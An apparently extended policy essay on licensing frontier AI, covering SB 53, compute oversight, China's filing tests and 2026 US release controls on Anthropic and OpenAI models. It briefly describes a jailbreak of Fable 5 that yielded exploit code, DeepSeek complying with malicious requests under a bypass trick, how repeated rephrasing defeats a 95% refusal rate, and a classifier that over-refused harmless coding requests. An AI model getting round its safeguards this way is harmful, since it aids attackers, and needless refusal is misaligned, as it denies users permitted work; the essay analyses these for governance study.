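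SB 53 does not say which capabilities are too dangerous. The developer sets its own thresholds, publishes them and must then keep to its framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Most leading developers already had voluntary frameworks when the law took effect in January 2026. The versions they published in 2025 treated biological weapons quite differently:

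| Developer | What called for stronger measures | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Google DeepMind | It helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Tighten security and review the case for release |
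| Meta | It significantly helps someone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Withhold the model, and stop development if it would uniquely enable the scenario |
| OpenAI | It gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Release only with sufficient safeguards |
| xAI | It answers at least one in twenty restricted questions | Improve the safeguards before release |

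xAI's measure is the easiest to check, but it depends entirely on which questions the company asks, and a single correct answer could be the one that matters. The other thresholds are closer to the real danger but rely on words such as "significantly". A reader cannot tell from these documents which company would be first to hold back a given model. Publication still has some value, because employees, journalists and the attorney general can compare what a company does with what it promised. A common set of tests, with results in the same format, would be much more useful.

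### Chips and data centres

Governments can also watch production through its supply chain, without asking the developer. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. A developer that achieves 40% of that speed would need around 32,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, so a power company, a chip seller and probably a cloud provider would all know about the project.

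Few laws take advantage of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also told owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later. California's SB 1047 would have required similar checks, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, as CSIS notes. The EU requires data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, which helps officials find computing capacity but not learn what it is used for.

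Better algorithms weaken this kind of oversight. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold improvement each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take about 5,400 of the same chips after one year and 900 after two. Those 900 chips would draw little more than one megawatt, as many ordinary data centres do. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole project.

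Identity checks would still be worthwhile for the largest customers. They cost little compared with the chips, and companies exploring new capabilities will probably keep using as much compute as they can afford. A supervisor could use the checks to identify which companies to question, but not to determine whether their models are safe.

### Relying on the developer's word

Most of these duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The hiring company chooses its own test data, and a frontier developer chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the same reliance on self-reporting in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, the developer would decide what to redact, on grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit would check whether the company had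 followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. Khan recommends a fixed list of contents, a confidential unredacted copy for the regulator, and someone to settle disputes about redactions.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that a written record makes dishonesty riskier. A company that reported no bias in 2027 cannot easily claim in 2029 that it never looked. But this deters cheating only if inspections are likely enough. If skipping a proper bias test saves €50,000 and an authority inspects one file in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed €5 million to make cheating unprofitable, even if every inspection exposed the shortcut.

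Even if developers understand their products best, the case for letting them certify their own work is weaker for AI than for the many ordinary goods whose makers already do so. The owner of a faulty toaster usually notices the fault, while an applicant whom software ranked unfairly does not. Requiring developers of hiring tools to file their test plan with the authority before running the test would be an inexpensive improvement, because they couldn't then quietly drop an embarrassing result. Frontier models justify more expensive checks, including tests by the supervisor itself, because a mistaken assurance about a dangerous model may be impossible to correct after release.

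## Should AI need a licence, and how would one work?

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. When a maker certifies its own product, officials who doubt the product have to find the fault while people are already using it. Under licensing, the maker can't release the product until it has settled the officials' doubts.

Licensing attracted prominent supporters in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was more cautious, and argued that licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where large-scale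 harm is possible and other rules seem inadequate. Congress passed no licensing law. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight. By then, OpenAI no longer wanted the government to be able to block a release.

### What would need the licence?

A government could license the company, the model, the use or the auditor.

| Licence for | Familiar example | What the applicant must show | What it can miss |
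|---|---|---|---|
| The company | A bank | Competent managers, good security, working controls | One unusually dangerous model from a well-run company |
| The model | A medicine | This version is safe enough to release | Later changes, and careless customers |
| The use | A nuclear plant at a particular site | This system is safe for this task, in this setting | Uses for which nobody applied |
| The auditor | An accountant who audits listed companies | Expertise and independence | An honest audit against a weak standard |

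*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues for licensing each use of AI. It proposes a machine-readable score for each deployment, based on risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, control and how easy the system is to audit. The same model might then get permission to write job advertisements but not to rank applicants. This suits the hiring assistant, whose danger comes from its task. But businesses put AI to new uses every day, and no authority could approve them all, so this kind of licence would have to be limited to a short list of sensitive uses, much like the EU's.

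Some proposals would also require a licence for the computers. In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. ControlAI, a campaign group that fears human extinction, proposes a similar structure in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would require a licence for training runs from 10^25 operations and for data centres from 10^17 operations a second. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed, but running at 40% of it, they would take almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The data-centre licence would therefore cover many sites that are too slow to train a frontier model alone, but it would also apply to a developer that spread its training across them.

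For frontier AI, it seems best to license the company and also check each major new model. The company licence covers theft, sabotage and internal use, which a decision about one product would miss. The model check covers a sudden jump in ability at a company that has behaved well so far. Licensed auditors could do part of the checking for either.

### What medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants can teach

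A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually progress from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients. The company then applies to sell the drug and must show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It can't sell the drug until the FDA approves its application.

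AI licensing could borrow gradual exposure from drug trials, starting with a few vetted users before the general public. The drug approval timetable wouldn't work, though. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, by which time any AI model would be obsolete. Drug trials also measure side effects in people who aren't trying to cause them. Criminals will search for whatever makes a model dangerous, so the average result among ordinary users is a poor guide to the worst case.

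The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design, then a production certificate that lets the manufacturer make copies. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) bases a detailed scheme for frontier AI on this process. The comparison works well in one respect, because a developer runs many identical copies of one model, so a design fault affects all of them. But aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, and nobody can do the equivalent for a language model.

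Aviation also shows how approval can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane without fully understanding a flight-control system whose importance Boeing had played down. It had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees. An AI regulator with a small technical staff would be tempted to leave checking to the companies it regulates.

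A nuclear plant traditionally needs one permit for construction and another licence to operate, so the regulator can intervene before anything dangerous exists. Mark and Scher think the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) insistence on features that prevent accidents applies directly to AI, where the equivalents would be computers with no outside connection and barriers against copying a model's weights. But the NRC's pace is too slow for AI. It took almost four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which is tolerable for a machine meant to run for decades.

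### One model's path through a licensing regime

Suppose a licensed developer plans a model that it expects to be much better than its last one at finding software flaws. The licensing process below combines features of several proposals.

The developer applies before training, stating what capabilities it expects the model to have, where it will train the model and who will have access to the weights. Smith would make precautions against hackers and disloyal staff a condition of the licence, since a thief can steal a model long before its release. Salvador recommends estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. If a partly trained model already exceeds the capabilities forecast for the finished one, the regulator has grounds to ask for a pause.

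The developer also starts its safety case. The main claim might be that public release won't give amateurs significant help in breaking into hospital networks. Three further claims could support it: the model refuses such requests, users can't easily get round the refusals, and the company will spot and block those who do. The developer must provide evidence for each claim, and the regulator must find the weakest one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Traditional safety engineering also covers whether the developer made careful decisions throughout. A draft at the application stage would help, because the developer could still change the design if a reviewer found a flaw in the argument.

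Government examiners would then test the model. They would first switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do, then switch them back on and try to defeat them. If the model can break into a well-defended network but the safeguards hold, the decision would depend on how long they are likely to last.

The regulator can approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions. Here it might allow only vetted security companies to use the model for the first sixty days, forbid publication of the weights, and require the developer to monitor requests and report break-ins. Conditions are often better than a refusal. In this case, they could let defenders use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar.

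Developers update their models often, so the licence needs a rule for changes. ControlAI proposes approving a new application automatically if it closely resembles an existing licence and involves no significant gain in capability. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Either way, the regulator should compare each update with the last version it tested. If it compared each update only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a very different model without triggering a test.

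If a model's safeguards fail after it is licensed, the regulator can withdraw the licence or restrict access. This takes effect quickly if the model runs on the developer's own servers, though a hospital that relies on it may need a few weeks to switch to an older version. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so the model needs to pass a stricter test before the developer publishes the weights.

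### The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the government's testing centre, before public release, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

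| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "The most capable", with no threshold | Over 10^25 operations, if the developer has AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Main outside examiner | CAISI | A qualified independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later |
| After a bad result | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides, then publishes the findings and its response | An agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use |
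| If the examiner runs out of time | The developer may release without penalty | Too little time for a proper evaluation counts as a violation |
| State laws | Federal law replaces those on the same frontier risks | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures |

OpenAI's plan would still put some pressure on developers. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to say so publicly, and federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had skipped evaluation. But Khan points out that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Congress could weaken it without amending the law, by cutting the centre's budget until it missed its deadlines.

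A deadline is reasonable because without one, an understaffed agency could hold up good products indefinitely. If the FDA doesn't respond in time, a company may start a small trial of a drug but may not sell it to everyone. An AI law could similarly let a developer offer its model to a limited group of customers if the agency missed its deadline, while the evaluation continued.

Anthropic's plan is tougher, but its main option isn't a licence in the strict sense. Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares the plan to the FAA and writes that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". The framework lists a range of ways to do this, which lawmakers could combine. In the main one, the agency could stop a model after a violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers wouldn't need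 the agency's permission for each release.

Two of the suggested safeguards would narrow the power further. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, even a serious warning from government scientists, unless the developer or its evaluator agreed. The other would make the agency go to court for every remedy except a temporary one imposed when a catastrophe is imminent. Going to court protects companies against arbitrary decisions and causes only a modest delay. Forbidding the agency to use its own tests seems a mistake, particularly while the independent evaluators are so new.

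### How accurate must the test be?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, and one of them is too dangerous to release. The regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones. In an average year, the results would be:

| | Refused | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Acceptable models | 1.9 | 17.1 | 19 |
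| Total | 2.7 | 17.3 | 20 |

Only 0.8 of the 2.7 refusals, or about 30%, are right. Developers would complain, with some justification, that most refusals were wrong. But the public would face a dangerous release once every five years instead of once a year.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a model would bring its users $2 billion in benefits a year, and a wrong refusal delays it by three months. Each wrong refusal then costs $500 million, and 1.9 a year cost $950 million. The test prevents 0.8 dangerous releases a year, so it pays for itself if each one would do more than about $1.2 billion of damage (950 ÷ 0.8). That is close to the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53.

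Delays in reviewing models could easily cost more than wrongly refusing them. If the review holds up each of the nineteen acceptable models for a month, users lose another $3.2 billion a year, and the damage needed to justify the test rises to about $5.1 billion. Examiners should therefore start work while the developer is still running its own tests.

If one model in 200 were dangerous, instead of one in 20, about 4% of refusals would be right. A dangerous release would then have to cause about $12 billion of damage to justify the test, ignoring the month's wait.

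A regulator could reduce wrong refusals by retesting every model that fails and refusing only those that fail again. If the second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, wrong refusals would fall from 1.9 a year to 0.19, and 77% of refusals would be right. But the regulator would miss 36% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If a wrong refusal costs $500 million, retesting is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than about $5.3 billion of damage. Retesting would therefore suit models that might help with fraud, but the regulator should accept more wrong refusals for models that might help start a pandemic.

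Nobody knows how often examiners would wrongly approve or refuse a model. A regulator could begin to measure this by secretly giving its examiners some harmless models and some that researchers had trained to have a dangerous ability. It should also expect the share of submitted models that are dangerous to change. If developers fix their worst models before applying, a smaller share of refusals will be correct, even though licensing is working.

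### The case for licensing

A licence is most useful when nobody can undo the harm, because a fine imposed afterwards doesn't retrieve stolen weights or stop an epidemic. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the FAA only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they doubt that society could safely wait for a disaster before regulating advanced AI.

Companies also profit from haste while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns a company an extra $200 million but adds a 1% chance of $50 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $500 million, so the early release is a net loss for society. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and it gains by releasing early even if courts would make it pay everything it owns. Requiring a licence takes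 this choice away from the company and its competitors, so a cautious company needn't fear that a rival will release first.

Licensing also gets regulators better information from companies. Salvador recommends considering approval even within other kinds of regulation, because it encourages openness and compliance. A developer that needs approval has good reason to answer questions quickly and fully, while the threat of a fine encourages it to say as little as possible.

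Amodei argues that the evidence has changed since 2023, when Anthropic supported only transparency laws because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview convinced him that binding rules were now due. Amodei heads the company that sells the model, so he isn't a neutral judge, but this is the sort of evidence that Anderljung and colleagues had asked for. It supports licensing models with dangerous abilities of that kind, but not AI in general.

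### The case against, and some replies

The most basic objection to licensing is that a regulator can't certify safety without a standard for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to make rules for accepting risk consistent across developers as an open question. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. Without shared rules and measures, a regulator might refuse one company's model and approve another's that is equally risky.

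Drug regulation had a similar problem. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their products work, but the FDA did not define an adequate trial in regulation until 1970. Having to make decisions pushed the agency to develop the standard, though some early decisions were bound to be arbitrary. An AI regulator could make fewer arbitrary decisions by at first refusing models only on a few grounds that it can test reasonably well, such as hacking, and adding others as the tests improve.

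Delay is a serious drawback of licensing, as the invented example showed, and American law could lengthen it. Mark and Scher expect the courts to require a new act of Congress before any agency can license AI. The agency would then have to follow slow procedures each time it changed its rules. They consider this a bigger obstacle to licensing than free-speech law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Congress could help by writing the main dangers and deadlines into the statute and leaving the choice of tests to the agency.

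Licences can also protect established companies from competition. An application that costs $20 million to prepare would use 4% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.04% if it earns $50 billion. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they approach the frontier. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small companies, though one could still cross them just as it became a serious competitor. The government could charge fees in proportion to revenue and do more of the testing itself for smaller applicants.

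Political abuse is harder to prevent. An official who can delay a product worth billions can demand favours that have nothing to do with safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation call the Trump administration's approach "haphazard at best" and criticise the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The foundation and its allies filed a court brief against the Pentagon's actions.

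Supporters of licensing can reply that officials already influence releases without a licensing law, as they did with GPT-5.6. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for such decisions. A statute with written grounds, published reasons and a quick appeal would be harder to abuse than informal pressure. But it would be an improvement only if it replaced that pressure, because companies would have more to fear if officials kept both.

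### Is a licence censorship?

American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people ask permission before they speak. A licence for AI models might be such a rule if models count as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees with Mark and Scher that a model's weights probably don't count as speech, because they are mainly instructions for a machine.

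Another essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because they are models of human expression. *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, from the think tank TechFreedom, argues instead that the public has a right to receive what AI writes. That is a good argument against a licence that depends on a chatbot's political opinions, but a much weaker one against a licence that depends on whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this distinction and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on code because of what it does.

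Some dangers consist of words, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Courts might then apply their strictest test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a licensing requirement could pass this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Their analysis warrants some caution because *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents it as a starting point, and the subject is outside the expertise of the team that supervised the work.

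Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licence without waiting for the courts to settle the question. Mark and Scher list the protections that courts have required when a licence affects speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last comes from a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, which required a censor to prove that a film was not protected. This conflicts with how medicines are licensed, because a drug company must prove that its own product is safe.

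An American law that copied the FDA too closely would therefore be risky. A safer law would let the agency pause a release for a short, fixed period, during which the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. The developer would still have to hand over the model and its safety case beforehand, because otherwise the government could rarely prove the danger in time.

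## What has happened where governments already control the release of AI?

Officials in both China and the United States have kept finished AI products from the public until the developer satisfied them, although neither country has a law that calls this licensing. Chinese rules call the procedure a "filing", and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 describes a "voluntary framework". The two countries' experience with these controls is the closest thing to a test of licensing.

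### China: who files, and with whom

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in 2023. It applies to services that reach the public in mainland China and could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every general chatbot. A company that uses generative AI only for research or internal work doesn't have to file, though its project may need the ethics review described earlier. The hiring assistant would probably be exempt too, because it serves employers rather than the public.

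A company that developed its own model needs the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which helps foreign companies publish apps in China. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has already filed can instead complete a simpler registration with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Digital Policy Alert notes that in both cases the product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

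For a full filing, the developer assesses its own service or pays someone else to do it. It then sends the provincial office the assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and an account officials can use to try the model. The office checks the documents and tests the service before passing the application to the national regulator, which makes the final decision.

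### The question banks

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out unusually concrete tests in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which was later developed into a national standard, GB/T 45654, that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "core socialist values", a heading that covers subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and health, and five concern business misconduct. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

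| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items, read by people | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

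A developer can't pass the test in the last row with a model that refuses every awkward question. The test's question bank must cover China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

Pass marks like these make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome text, where one bad answer does limited damage, but they would be far too low for dangerous instructions. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions passes, but if each rephrased attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried fourteen times would have about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51).

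The tests also leave out most of what worries people about frontier models. None of the 31 risks is the ability to break into computer networks, help make a pathogen or escape the operator's control. China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss such dangers, but it isn't a test that models must pass before release. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. CAISI is also tasked with defending American industry, and DeepSeek's own app may filter answers that the model alone would give. Still, the result suggests that a developer can meet China's content rules while leaving its model easy to misuse.

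### How long filing takes, and how many get through

Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Measures took effect. Other companies have waited much longer. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that officials had come to the company's office and tested the model in a conference room. The company failed the first time, for reasons the employee found unclear, and asked other firms what to change. It passed the second time, after a process that took months.

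The number of filed services has still grown quickly. Official figures show 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui 2025, in the state newspaper *China Daily*). In 2025, another 446 services completed the national filing, bringing the total to 748, and local offices registered 330 more applications (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). In May 2026, the regulator announced 72 more filings for March and April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*).

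That is nearly two filings per working day, so a compulsory check before release has not prevented a large industry from growing. At that rate, few services can have received the weeks of expert attention that a frontier model needs. The regulator publicly lists the services that passed but not those that failed, and it doesn't report how passed services behave later. Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether filing reduces even the kinds of harm covered by the tests.

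Officials can still act after release. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the regulator may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content. It also reports that the founder of Alien Chat was criminally prosecuted over pornography that the service generated. App stores must check compliance before they list a product, which also makes the filing hard to avoid in practice.

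### Washington's voluntary framework

The American government took up the question of controlling AI releases because of concerns about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company shared it only with selected partners for defensive use. By June, according to InfoQ (2026), it had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Finding these flaws made it possible to repair them, but a criminal with the same tool could find and exploit such flaws.

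In late May, Trump declined to sign an order on advanced models because it might stifle innovation. On 2 June he signed one that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found almost identical, except that the government's early access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

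1. Security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its unfinished model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the defenders of critical infrastructure can prepare before everyone else gets the model.

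Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not sue merely because officials had treated the voluntary process as compulsory.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block the model's most dangerous hacking skills. Officials had told the company that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several people who spoke to Fox Business.

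On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both versions off for everybody.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything else. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the jailbreak, which administration officials believed gave access to Mythos' full hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only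 a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder description of the jailbreak. The jailbreak led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the comparison. The government published neither its letter nor any test results.

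The security case for acting doesn't depend entirely on who was right. That Friday, officials knew of a hole in the safeguards of a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people, and they could not yet know how large the hole was. A model can be switched back on after a weekend, but nobody can undo a theft of data. This is a good argument for a short pause, but a weaker one for a pause of nearly three weeks, since checking whether older models can do the same thing should take days.

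The export control was also poorly suited to the danger, because it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak too. The public lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. The defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it as well, while attackers kept any other models they had.

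### An unusual use of export law

The Commerce Department has long used private "is-informed" letters to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters have often stopped sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner in the world.

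Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, raises two further doubts. The department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

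Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Few other arguments are available because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies. A judge therefore can't simply ask whether the department's reasons were good enough.

### How the controls ended

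On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable became publicly available again the next day, after nineteen days offline.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for forbidden requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, Fable would also refuse harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Their assessment is reassuring about Fable, but it weakens the case for having kept the model offline, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

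Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter for Reuters, reported that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. This looks very much like a conditional licence that a statute might create, but no statute defines which conditions the government may set.

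Anthropic publicly promised more than Reuters described, including early access to the safeguards as well as the models, staff to help government testers, and computing power for joint research. It also proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. On 12 June, a published scale like this would have been more useful for the two sides to debate than whether the company had returned calls quickly enough.

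### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Two White House offices asked it to release the model to a small group first, and Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get it initially. Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, which announced the limited release on 26 June, argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company's own tests had put the model below its "critical" threshold for hacking. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

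CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. This was formally correct, but Altman had just watched the government take a competitor's best product off the market.

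### The unpublished framework and later releases

In early August, officials presented the finished framework to a handful of companies and said they would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes its contents based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covered models that were closed-source, were "state-of-the-art" and posed national security risks, but it didn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

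Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies could not photograph or scan the document, so they were working largely from memory. Firms outside the room knew even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that they would not volunteer for the process as a result. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the White House had still declined to hand over key documents.

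Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, attackers would learn which skills it considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well on the test. Publishing the definition of a covered model, the deadline and the name of the official who decides would not help attackers in this way.

The next big releases went more smoothly, at least in public. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, the same division as in June (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" threshold. OpenAI had chosen to slow the release to add safety tests, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's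 precautions at length but doesn't mention a government review. Even if these models went through the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, outsiders can't tell what the reviews changed unless the results are published.

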